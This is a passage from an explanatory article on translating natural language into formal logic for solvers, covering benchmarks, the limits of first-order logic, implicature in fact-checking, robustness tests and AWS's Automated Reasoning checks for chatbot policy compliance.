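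Five disagreements came from sentences like "Some student admires every teacher". In the reference translation, one student admires them all, while FOL-Proof also allows a different student for each teacher, a reading some English speakers accept. The other five came from sentences like "Some dog does not bark", for which FOL-Proof certified ¬∃x (Dog(x) ∧ Bark(x)), meaning "no dog barks". On PrOntoQA there were 42 disagreements, all from sentences like "Cats are not dogs", for which it certified "not every cat is a dog".

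Clark and Katz note that if these cases count as genuine ambiguity, FOL-Proof's accuracy on both benchmarks is 100%. Counting the sentence about the admiring students as ambiguous is fair. But almost nobody who says "some dog does not bark" means that no dog barks, as they also recognise, and a solver given the formula for "no dog barks" would prove that Rex does not bark. A certificate shows that the grammar permits a reading, but FOL-Proof doesn't check whether the writer meant it.

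### From certified formulas to answers

Clark and Katz also measured the effect on complete problems. Language models translated the premises and the question, and an ordinary program drew the conclusions. Under the strict policy, the program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question. The table gives the yield and, in brackets, the selective accuracy, both as percentages.

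| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first formula that runs | 76.5 (85.2) | 85.3 (88.4) | 51.1 (98.6) |
| Use a certified formula if there is one, otherwise an unchecked one | 79.0 (88.0) | 92.8 (96.1) | 87.4 (100) |
| Answer only if everything is certified | 25.5 (100) | 70.2 (100) | 56.7 (100) |

Under the strict policy, the program answered more than 23,000 questions without a mistake. Many of them share a text (ProofWriter's 20,058 questions come from 985 texts), so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent questions would provide. Still, no other policy came close on ProofWriter and RuleTaker.

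The yield is low because every sentence must pass. On ProofWriter, the strict policy produced about 51 fewer correct answers and about 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than using unchecked formulas. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. For many purposes the middle policy looks better because it raised yield on all three benchmarks, but its answers don't come with a certificate for every premise.

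A rejected formula can also go back to the model for repair. On 500 rejected LongFaithCheck translations, with three attempts each, the model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases when it was only asked to try again. Adding a short diagnosis of the fault raised this to 22.8%. When FOL-Proof also showed the model the formulas from the grammar closest to its attempt, the rate was 62.6%, and adding counterexamples from Z3 did not improve it.

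The last two figures measure different things. A model given only a diagnosis has to find the correction, while one given the grammar's formulas can copy one. In that case the grammar has produced the translation, and a program could use its formula directly. The closest formula may also be a reading that the writer did not intend.

### Where FOL-Proof stops working

FOL-Proof's formulas have no functions or equality. It therefore cannot handle "the only exam was in logic", because the usual translation needs equality to express that every exam is identical to that one. It also excludes words such as "may" and "must", most uses of tense, many relative clauses, and pronouns that refer back to an earlier sentence. Long sentences are difficult because the number of scope readings can grow as fast as the number of ways to order the quantifiers, which is up to 6 for three quantifiers and up to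 40,320 for eight.

The choice of signature matters here too. RuleTaker translates "the cat" as a name, while PrOntoQA uses a predicate, Cat(x). The grammar does not determine which is right, so Clark and Katz built a separate profile for each kind of text, with rules for translating such phrases. For "Every student passed some exam", the usual rules would yield formula 1, in which Passed relates a student to an exam. Without a special profile, FOL-Proof would not certify PassedSomeExam or the version with grades, though both are defensible.

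A language model helped write the profiles, and people tested the rules on examples that included benchmark cases. The rules are fixed afterwards, so the same formula always gets the same verdict. But the results measure how FOL-Proof performs on text that someone has already prepared it to handle. A new subject would need a new profile, and a wrong rule there could make FOL-Proof certify wrong formulas.

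The test sentences in all four benchmarks also vary far less in structure than those in a newspaper or a contract, because programs generated them from templates or small grammars. Clark and Katz therefore have reliable formulas for a narrow range of sentences. Boxer could handle almost any ordinary sentence, but nobody knew how many of its formulas were right.

Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5-mini, all 2024 models with at most about 7 billion parameters, wrote the translations. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on sentences this simple. With one of them as the translator, a strict gate would have fewer errors to catch but would still abstain on the same unsupported sentences, so it would lose about as many answers for less benefit. The 2024 models also served as the competing judges, and a current model would probably do much better in that role too. Nobody has yet compared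 FOL-Proof with a current model on long sentences.

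## What ordinary language conveys beyond first-order formulas

FOL-Proof abstains on "may", "must" and most uses of tense. Adding conversion rules would not fully solve this, because some sentences have no first-order formula with the same meaning unless the translator adds new kinds of object, such as times or possible situations. Other sentences have an exact formula, but readers infer more from them than the formula expresses. A solver cannot detect either problem.

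### Sentences that do not fit first-order logic

"Most dogs bark" is true when barking dogs outnumber silent ones. If D is the set of dogs, B is the set of things that bark, and bars give the size of a set, the condition is |D ∩ B| > |D − B|. With exactly three dogs, a first-order formula can express this by requiring two different dogs that bark:

∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ Dog(x) ∧ Dog(y) ∧ Bark(x) ∧ Bark(y))

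With five dogs, a formula for "most dogs bark" has to require that at least three bark, and no single formula works for every number of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) explains this limit with a machine that inspects objects one at a time. To check "every dog barks", the machine only has to remember whether it has found a silent dog. To check "at least three dogs bark", it only has to count to three. "Most" needs a running tally that can grow without limit, but the logician Johan van Benthem proved that every quantifier definable in first-order logic can be checked with a fixed amount of memory.

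Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper published a proof in 1981 that first-order formulas cannot express "most". Geurts, in *Unary quantification revisited*, points out that they also proved a stronger result, that "most" remains inexpressible even if we add a quantifier meaning "more than half of all things". Suppose the domain contains 3 dogs and 97 teapots. "For more than half of all things, if it is a dog, it barks" is true even when all three dogs are silent, because the teapots are not dogs and so satisfy the conditional. "More than half of all things are dogs that bark" is false even when all three bark. Neither sentence means "most dogs bark", and Barwise and Cooper's theorem shows that no other formula using this quantifier does either.

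Losing such words means losing inferences that people find easy. Westerståhl, in a handbook chapter also titled *Generalized Quantifiers*, gives this one:

1. More than 90 percent of the students passed the exam.
2. At least 10 percent of the students play tennis.
3. So some student who plays tennis passed the exam.

Fewer than 10 percent failed, so the tennis players cannot all have failed. A prover cannot derive line 3 if the translator has turned line 1 into a single predicate such as MoreThan90PercentPassed.

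Other everyday sentences cause different problems:

- **"The tenant must pay the rent."** The connectives cannot build "must" out of Pay(tenant), because whether tenants must pay does not depend on whether they do.
- **"Anna believes that the animal in the garden is a wolf."** First-order predicates apply to objects, so a whole statement cannot be the thing Anna believes. If the animal is Rex, first-order logic also lets a prover swap one description for the other, but Anna may not believe that Rex is a wolf.
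- **"Rex was a puppy."** The formula Puppy(rex) has no tense, so it contradicts the facts that Rex is an adult and that no adult is a puppy.
- **"Anna is tall."** It seems harmless to add that anyone one millimetre shorter than a tall person is also tall. But 500 uses of this rule lead from a tall person of 2 metres to a "tall" person of 1.5 metres.
- **"Birds fly."** If this means that all birds fly, one penguin contradicts it, and in classical logic anything then follows.

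### Times, worlds and events as objects

The usual workaround is to add objects. For the puppy, the translator adds times:

∃t (Before(t, now) ∧ Puppy(rex, t))

For the tenant, it adds possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "Must" then means that the tenant pays in every world where everyone does what they should:

∀w (Acceptable(w) → Pay(tenant, w))

Boxer used the same device for "John thinks that Mary smokes". The results are ordinary first-order formulas, which any first-order prover can process.

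The prover needs axioms about times and possible worlds when formulas treat them as objects. If Rex was a puppy before the flood and the flood came before Anna's birth, the prover needs an axiom that "before" is transitive to derive that Rex was a puppy before Anna's birth. "The tenant must pay" should imply "the tenant may pay", but this requires an axiom that at least one acceptable world exists. If the translator also adds the axiom that the actual world is acceptable, the prover will derive that every tenant who must pay does pay. That axiom suits "necessarily" but not "must" in a lease, so the right axioms depend on which sense of the word the writer meant.

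Translators often treat events as objects as well. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, give a formula for "The father and son kicked the ball". With the letters and the order changed, it is:

∃k ∃f ∃s ∃b (Kicked(k) ∧ Agent(k, f) ∧ Father(f) ∧ Agent(k, s) ∧ Son(s) ∧ Patient(k, b) ∧ Ball(b))

Here k is the kick, the agents are those who did it, and the patient is the thing they kicked. This representation keeps the details of the sentence, and a prover can drop any of them to derive a simpler statement.

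Their system tests whether an explanation supports a conclusion. In one example, a man and a woman sit on a park bench, the explanation is that they are at the park, and the conclusion is that people are outside. The prover cannot derive the conclusion because no formula connects being at a park with being outside. The system sends the failed step to a language model, which revises the explanation, and the prover tries again. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the prover at first accepted 41 of 100 explanations of everyday scenes and, in two sets of 100 school science questions, 17 and 7. After up to ten rounds of revision, it accepted 95, 90 and 73.

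These gains show that a model can supply missing premises, but a false premise can also complete a proof. For example, "All animals are mammals" would help prove many conclusions about animals. Quan and colleagues therefore ask the model to check each quantifier against its world knowledge, and they use the prover to look for contradictions among the axioms. Only the prover's check is reliable, and it misses any false axiom that is consistent with the others.

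In *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much such gaps matter. Their system, NL2FOL, translates an argument into one formula and uses a solver to decide whether the argument is a fallacy. Experts examined 100 mistakes the system made with GPT-4o and traced 54 to missing or wrong background knowledge. For example, it classified "Two dogs are fighting in a field, so they are outside" as a fallacy because it had no rule that things in a field are outside. On a test with equal numbers of fallacies and valid arguments, accuracy was 54% without background rules, barely better than guessing, and 78% when GPT-4o supplied them.

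One of their sample translations also shows how words like "most" and "must" can lose their meaning. The argument that everyone should like coffee because 95% of teachers do becomes like(coffee, 95%Teachers) → like(coffee, everyone). The formula treats "95% of teachers" as the name of a single object and drops "should". It is still good enough to expose the fallacy, but a solver could not use it to conclude that some teacher likes coffee.

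### Stronger logics in neural systems

Logicians have designed a logic for each of these sentences. Higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions, can define "most dogs bark" as "there is no way to pair every barking dog with a different silent one". But Per Lindström proved that any logic stronger than first-order logic lacks at least one of two central properties that first-order logic has. One of them is compactness, which means that every contradictory infinite set of sentences has a contradictory finite subset. Higher-order logic in its standard interpretation also has no complete set of inference rules, so no prover can find every conclusion that follows.

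Neural systems support these logics to very different degrees:

| Sentence | Logic that handles it | Support in neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| Most dogs bark | Higher-order, or first-order with an added quantifier | Scallop can count the objects on a finite list |
| The tenant must pay | Modal, with operators for "necessarily" and "possibly" | Provers handle it after a translation; language models follow its rules unreliably without extended reasoning |
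| Anna believes that ... | Modal, with an operator for belief | Mostly tests of what language models can do alone |
| Rex was a puppy | Temporal | Language models translate into linear temporal logic |
| Anna is tall | Fuzzy or probabilistic | Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth |
| Birds fly | Default, or probabilistic | Logic programs in DeepProbLog and Scallop; weighted rules in Markov logic |

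Defaults have the best support, because logic programming already treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. A program can contain the rule that x flies if x is a bird and the program cannot prove that x is abnormal. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program derives that Tweety flies, but it no longer does so if someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal. In first-order logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion.

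For tense, Lalwani and colleagues cite several neural translators from 2022 and 2023 that translate into linear temporal logic. This logic describes a sequence of moments with operators such as "always" and "until". It suits rules for machines but usually lacks quantifiers over objects. Vague words fit Logic Tensor Networks less neatly than the table suggests. A truth value of 0.6 for "tall" may mean that Anna is fairly tall or that the network cannot judge her height from the photograph, and training does not distinguish the two.

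The best evidence on modal logic comes from *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026), which uses 160 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair have the same premise and conclusion but differ in one rule. In half of the pairs, the rule is about whether objects can appear or disappear from one world to the next. In the other half, it is about which worlds are accessible from which. For example, suppose a signal is active in this world. If access always runs both ways, it follows that every accessible world can reach a world where the signal is active, because it can reach this one. This does not follow if every world can reach itself and any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one, but access need not run both ways, because there may be no way back. A program translated the problems into higher-order logic, and two provers determined the correct answers.

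A model scored a point only if it got both halves of a pair right. Giving the same answer to both would score 0%, guessing would score about 25%, and choosing an answer from the stated rule without reading the formula would score 50%. Four of the five models, all answering without extended reasoning, scored between 2.5% and 25.0%, so they were mostly ignoring the change of rule. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0% overall and 89.7% on the pairs where both its answers were readable. Turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1% on identical prompts.

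Current models can often follow an unfamiliar logic when they take the time to reason. Formal notation did not reliably help. On a smaller set of problems, one GPT-5.6 model scored 38% with named conditions in English, 6% with definitions spelled out and 44% in a notation for theorem provers. The problems were in stiff, computer-generated English, so they did not test whether a model can tell which kind of "must" an ordinary sentence contains.

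### A true claim that misleads

Even a perfect translation into the right logic leaves out what a sentence suggests without stating it. This matters for automated fact-checking, where some systems use a language model to translate a claim into formulas and a solver to test whether verified facts entail it. Others use natural logic, as the older NatLog system did, and compare the claim with the evidence phrase by phrase. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that both kinds of system will approve misleading claims.

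Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10% follows by the standard rule that A implies "A or B". But a reader will think that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the verified fact doesn't support. Chan and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that people understand "A or B" as a list of open possibilities. A speaker who knew that it was France would normally just say so. Philosophers of language call what a speaker suggests in this way an implicature.

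They give four more claims that follow from the same fact:

| Claim | What readers take from it |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France will go up 10%, and they will go up 10% | There will be two rises |
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up | If rates fall, they will not |
| If tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market | If they do go up, there will be no flood |
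| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up | It is possible that they will not |

Both "if" claims follow because the fact makes the conclusion of one true and the condition of the other false, and either is enough to make an "if" claim true when it is read as the arrow of classical logic. Interest rates and French goods are irrelevant to the inference.

No solver in these cases derives a false formula from a true one. Chan and colleagues call a claim "logically sound" if it follows validly from true premises, as every claim in the list does. They argue that this does not make a claim safe to publish. Their argument does not change what entailment means, so a system guaranteed only to report what its premises entail still meets that guarantee.

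Some of the examples also have a different cause from the one they propose. Many English speakers would call the claim about the flood unsupported, not merely misleading, because they take "if" to mean that the two parts are connected. On that reading, the arrow is a poor translation, and the inference would be invalid in a logic with a stricter conditional. Similarly, the claim about the repeated rise no longer follows if the translator treats each rise as an event and requires the two events to be different. The "or" and "possible" claims are clearer cases of implicature, since a speaker can take back the suggestion without contradiction: "It is possible that tariffs will go up. In fact, it is certain."

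### Checking what readers would infer

Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion". A language model lists what readers would probably conclude from a claim, a solver tests each conclusion against the verified facts, and the claim's score is the share that passes. For the tariff claim, the list might contain "tariffs will rise somewhere in Europe" and "countries other than France may face a rise". Only one of these follows from the facts, so the score is 0.5. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant or prejudiced conclusions, and suggest ignoring or discounting those in which the model has little confidence.

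Nobody has tested the proposal, and the score has some obvious weaknesses. If the model listed three more conclusions that follow trivially, the same misleading claim would score 0.8. A harmless conclusion can fail because an axiom is missing, as with the dogs in the field. Even "somewhere in Europe" requires a rule that France is in Europe. A claim can also lose points for repeating its source. If the source and the claim both say that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, readers will conclude that it might not raise them. That does not follow logically, so the score falls below 1. Comparing what readers conclude from the claim with what they conclude from the source would avoid this.

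The proposal depends on models that reason somewhat as people do, including in ways that logicians count as errors. Chan and colleagues therefore argue against training these models to conform strictly to formal logic, as the methods behind LoCo-LMs and Formal Logic Deduction do. They warn that such training could suppress the sensitivity to suggestion that a fact-checker needs, but they do not measure this loss. A designer could also use one model to translate and another to predict readers' conclusions, and only the second would need humanlike reasoning. Strict logic may not always require special training either, since DeepSeek V4 Flash followed stated logical rules far better with more reasoning and the same weights.

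They also answer several objections, including that a designer could simply add another test alongside entailment. They reply that if a claim must pass both tests, the system will reject reasonable statements that do not strictly follow, such as "the Federal Reserve may not raise rates" when the source says that it may. If a claim needs to pass only one, all the tariff claims get through. This reply works against a system that only passes or fails claims, but a system could also report that a claim is entailed and probably misleading, and leave the decision to an editor.

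Another objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer blunt falsehoods to statements with "or" and "if". Chan and colleagues reply that automated systems could learn to write technically true claims that pass a logical filter, though they cite no case of this. But their concern applies even without an ill-intentioned author, because official announcements and news reports often contain "or". They limit the concern to claims that already have this form and do not expect a solver to invent such claims unprompted.

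A third suggestion is to show users the derivation. Chan and colleagues doubt that most users would read it, or would recognise the problem if they did. In the tariff case the derivation is a single correct step, so the user would have to notice that the source mentions only France, which is easier to see in the source than in the derivation.

### Where the literal reading is the right one

The case for strict logic is stronger in contracts, policies and technical specifications. Suppose an airline lets passengers board if they have a passport or an identity card. When a passenger has a passport, the system concludes that the passenger has a passport or an identity card, and allows boarding. The same inference rule produced the misleading tariff claim, but here it misleads nobody, because the "or" is part of a condition and the system is not informing anyone about identity cards.

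Literal reading can also expose a gap in a document. If a lease promises the return of the deposit "if the tenant gives notice by 1 March", most readers will assume that late notice forfeits it. A solver will report that the lease does not settle the matter, and the landlord can then write "only if". A program that assumed forfeiture would hide the gap. It is also important that a system handling legal text applies the stated rules rather than familiar ones, which is why Andrieu and Sileo test whether systems do this.

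So far, this argument is mostly about what such systems could do. Brunello and colleagues report that almost no complete systems exist for reliably translating collections of written specifications. Few of the studies they survey deal with background axioms, but a contract depends on many, from the meaning of "month" to the law of the place where the parties signed it.

The literal formula also does not always match what the parties agreed. If a lease states that the tenant may keep a cat or a dog, everyone understands that the tenant may choose. In standard modal logic, the obvious formula is true even if a cat is allowed and a dog is forbidden, so a solver could not conclude from it that a dog is allowed. To get the right answer from the solver, a translator has to write two permissions, one for each animal, although the sentence contains only one "may" and an "or".

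## How the gains hold up on wider inputs, 2024 to 2026

A system that translates a lease into logic can misread any of its dozens of sentences. Earlier neural-symbolic methods had already done worse on data unlike their training data. BERT applied rules almost perfectly but did worse on problems from a different generator, and LoCo-LMs were less consistent on new facts. From 2024, researchers altered logic problems to test whether using a solver makes a system less sensitive to such changes. Amazon also began selling a solver-based service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written policies.

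### How small errors add up

If a program translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the probability that it translates all 20 sentences of a document correctly is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For 50 sentences, it is about 0.08. To get all 20 right nine times in ten, the program would need a probability of about 0.995 per sentence.

The estimate is too pessimistic if the hard sentences are concentrated in a few documents, or if an answer depends on only part of the text. If a proof uses five of the 20 sentences, the probability that all five are correct is 0.77. But a malformed formula anywhere in the document can stop the solver from running, and an answer of "unknown" is reliable only if no other sentence would have settled the question.

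Suppose also that a perfect checker finds every mistranslation, and the system abstains whenever there is one. Of 100 such documents, it answers questions about 36, all correctly, so its selective accuracy is 100% and its yield is 36%. A language model that answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right has a selective accuracy and a yield of 80%. Reporting only selective accuracy would make the system look better than the language model, and reporting only yield would hide the model's 20 wrong answers. FOL-Proof's strict policy likewise gave no wrong answers but had a low yield on ProofWriter.

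### Irrelevant sentences

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, added irrelevant sentences to problems from LogicBench, a collection of short arguments that GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked. The added sentences included facts from Wikipedia, rules from FOLIO such as "All dresses are clothes", and trivial truths such as "True is not false". Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1, answered yes or no, either on their own or by writing formulas for the theorem prover Vampire.

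On the original problems, the two approaches did about equally well. Whatever sentences the researchers added, the models' average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% without the prover, but it fell by 4 to 11 points with it. The Wikipedia sentences did little harm, apparently because the models left them out of their formulas. The FOLIO rules looked like premises, so the models tried to translate them and often wrote formulas that the prover could not read. Accuracy kept falling as the researchers added more of these rules.

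The program guessed at random when the formulas did not run, so the scores overstate the quality of the translations. With the FOLIO rules added, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 produced usable formulas for only 4% of the problems but scored 52%, almost entirely by guessing. GPT-4o-mini's formulas ran for 74% of the problems, and 80% of those answers were correct, so it solved about 59% of all the problems without guessing. Random guesses on the rest added about 13 points, giving the reported 73%. With chain of thought and no prover, GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

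As with Logic-LM, showing the models their errors produced more formulas that ran but did not consistently raise accuracy.

### Negated premises

Hoppe and colleagues also negated part of a premise so that the correct answer changed. A text might state, for example, that all men are immortal. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average, with or without the prover. The prover, Vampire, uses only the formulas it is given, so a premise that contradicts common knowledge cannot mislead it. The formulas ran about as often as before, so the models must have mistranslated more of the premises. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points when it wrote standard logical symbols and 12 when it used TPTP, a plain-text notation for theorem provers.

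Part of the fall may come from the different balance of answers in the two sets. About 65% of the original problems had the answer "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 65%. The altered set had 160 problems, half with each answer, so the same program would have scored 50%.

### New nouns and new wording

Another alteration replaces the nouns in a problem with implausible ones but leaves the logic and the answer unchanged. Every "dog" might become a "teapot", for example. This should not affect a solver, which treats Dog and Teapot alike. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, compared LINC with chain of thought on 81 FOLIO problems that other researchers had altered in this way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

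| Model | Chain of thought, original | Chain of thought, new nouns | LINC, original | LINC, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 (7B) | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 87.7 | 86.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 92.6 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 88.9 | 90.1 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

The new nouns changed LINC's score by at most five points (four problems). Chain of thought lost about 26 points with Mistral and about 20 with Llama 3.1. But for every model, chain of thought still scored higher with the new nouns than LINC did with the original ones.

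On FOLIO's full validation set of 204 problems, chain of thought beat LINC by 3 to 20 points, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues then had the models explain each sentence before translating it. This raised LINC's score for all five models, but chain of thought still scored higher. As in LINC's original tests, a common failure was that Prover9 could not connect related predicates, such as Dog and CuteDog.

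Paraphrasing can break the links between sentences, whereas replacing a noun everywhere keeps them intact. If a text states that every dog is an animal and that Rex is a canine, a model may write Dog in one formula and Canine in the other. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) tests four models on six sets of problems with deliberately varied wording. Accuracy with a solver fell from 51% to 24%. Instructions to use one symbol per concept, together with worked examples, did not fix the problem. A solver therefore protects against unfamiliar words only if the translator still gives synonyms the same symbol.

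### Events in time

Answering questions about time requires both a correct list of events and correct reasoning about their order. *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck* (Tran, 2026) investigates which of these causes the errors. Llama 3 70B turns a text into a graph of events, and a rule-based program reasons about when each one starts and ends. Tran adds an "inconsistency signal" that combines contradictions among the times with an estimate of the neural network's uncertainty. When the signal is high, the system looks for more evidence or changes the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

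| Questions | Llama 3 alone | Rules alone | Llama 3 and rules | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with events supplied | 56.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TempReason, with events supplied | 46.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TimeX-NLI, partly explicit times | 55.0 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| TRACIE, stories with implicit events | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

The signal helped when a text gave conflicting times, but not with the stories. Suppose a story tells how Anna paid the restaurant bill and caught the last train, and the question is whether she ate before she travelled. If the model leaves the meal out of the graph, the graph contains no contradiction, so the signal stays low. The system's accuracy on TRACIE was 50.2%, and all 249 of its errors were false negatives, as we would expect from a program that answered "no" to almost everything on a balanced test.

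Tran concludes that the weak point is turning text into events, not reasoning about time. The perfect scores support this only for the rule-based program, which received the events in structured form. Llama 3 alone did badly even on those questions, so its own reasoning was also a weak point. The evidence from the stories is also indirect. A more decisive test would give the program a correct list of events for each story and measure how far its accuracy rose above 50%.

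### Checking a chatbot against company policy

In August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its Automated Reasoning checks service generally available, promising "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that AI responses follow a company's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. When a chatbot answers a question, other language models translate the question and answer into formulas, and a solver checks them against the rules.

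The logic is simpler than first-order logic. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a variable can be true or false, a number, or one item from a fixed list. Rules join variables with "and", "or", "not", "if ... then" and comparisons, and the list of operators includes no quantifiers. One rule gives parental leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service:

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

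The variables describe one employee at a time, so the rule works like propositional logic with numbers. This suits questions about a customer's own case, but it cannot directly express rules about how people are related.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the research behind the service. (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version in November 2025.) One example is a park with a $50 entry fee, reduced by 25% in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds a way to get in:

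1. Without credits, a 40% senior discount lowers the $37.50 fee to $22.50. A $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring it to $35.75, which is too much.
2. Visitors can pay up to half of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using them limits the discount to 25%, so the price before tax is $38.125.
3. The senior buys $15 of credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34.

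The chatbot's answer is therefore consistent with the rules but does not follow from them, because it depends on whether the senior uses credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the answer. Finding the exception required searching through combinations, the kind of task where solvers have helped most in other tests.

### What people have to review

Rules extracted from a policy document are useful only after someone checks them. AWS gives customers a report that links each rule and variable to the sentences it came from, and recommends testing the rules with realistic questions. Variable descriptions matter most for translation. If tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24.

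The program turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes per rule, reviewing all the rules once would take about 49 hours, not counting the variables.

An and colleagues tried the service on Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allowed several exceptions, such as denied boarding. The program translated both as hard rules, so they contradicted each other for a passenger who had been denied boarding, and the service returned "Impossible". A person had to rewrite the rules. The policy also left some questions open, such as whether a passenger who took a flight after a five-hour delay could still get a refund.

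After people spent several hours revising the rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers and none of 18 incorrect ones. Without the revisions, it had approved 11 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones. The test is small, and only about a third of the items were new to the people who revised the rules. A service that wrongly approved 15% of incorrect answers would still approve none of 18 about one time in twenty.

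AWS automated part of this work in June 2026. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions that often cause ambiguity. A policy revised this way can still be wrong on questions the tests don't cover, so the customer also needs tests that the tool has not used.

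### What "99%" measures

The main benchmark started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. The researchers made incorrect answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. The resulting 377 valid and 186 invalid items have not been released. Nobody corrected the rules the program extracted. Each method judged every item three times, making 1,689 decisions per method.

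An and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals. The service made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%. A program that never approved anything would score 100%, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers approved, which was 14.9%.

| Method | Valid answers approved, of 1,131 | Invalid answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were correct |
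|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 86.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

About one approval in 18 was wrong, which is the figure that matters to a customer with an approved answer. The solver-based service made far fewer wrong approvals than Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly because it approved far fewer answers. Claude approved more than three times as many valid answers, and its approvals were almost as reliable. A fairer comparison would make Claude stricter until it approved as few answers as the service, then count the errors of each.

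AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". This is close to the soundness figure, but accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, which was 42.4% on the benchmark. The score is low because the service did not approve 962 valid answers. Approving every answer would have scored 67.0%, but it would have approved every invalid one. An and colleagues argue that rejecting valid answers is acceptable in banking or medicine, where a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision.

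On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, but the service that approved the answers had also given the feedback used to revise them. On the ConditionalQA items, it approved 23.6% of answers after up to ten rounds, and a panel of three language models rejected about two fifths of the approved answers. The panel also rejects many valid answers, so the true error rate among them is probably lower.

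An approval covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service may approve if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. It also says that documents with nested conditions or contradictions may not translate cleanly.

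Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the service. Other researchers divide the work similarly. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model answers narrow questions about a document and quotes its evidence, and logical rules combine the answers to decide whether the document complies with a policy. Errors can add up here too. If a decision depends on ten answers, each independently correct with probability 0.95, all ten are correct about 60% of the time.

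### When translations disagree

Requiring several translations to agree reduces errors but does not show which translation is right. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at AWS, consider the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model might translate this as requiring some valid credentials, a secure connection that identifies both sides, or such a connection and a signed token. Each formula is stronger than the one before. If a security standard demands proof that the sender may make payments, enforcing the weakest formula would let unsafe requests through.

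In their method, a solver orders the candidate formulas from strong to weak. A language model then starts from a formula that is strict enough and works down, judging at each step whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows still satisfy the original rule. Only a wrong acceptance is dangerous, because a wrong rejection just leaves the result stricter than necessary.

On 20 cloud-security rules that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe formula, while choosing the most common translation did so five times. Asking the same model about each whole formula, without the ordering, also led to an unsafe choice in five cases, and in six others the model rejected every candidate. On another 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices by this method, but they checked only cases that a language model had flagged, so there may be more.

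### Wording, background knowledge and missing constructions

These failures have different causes, and stronger models help with some more than others.

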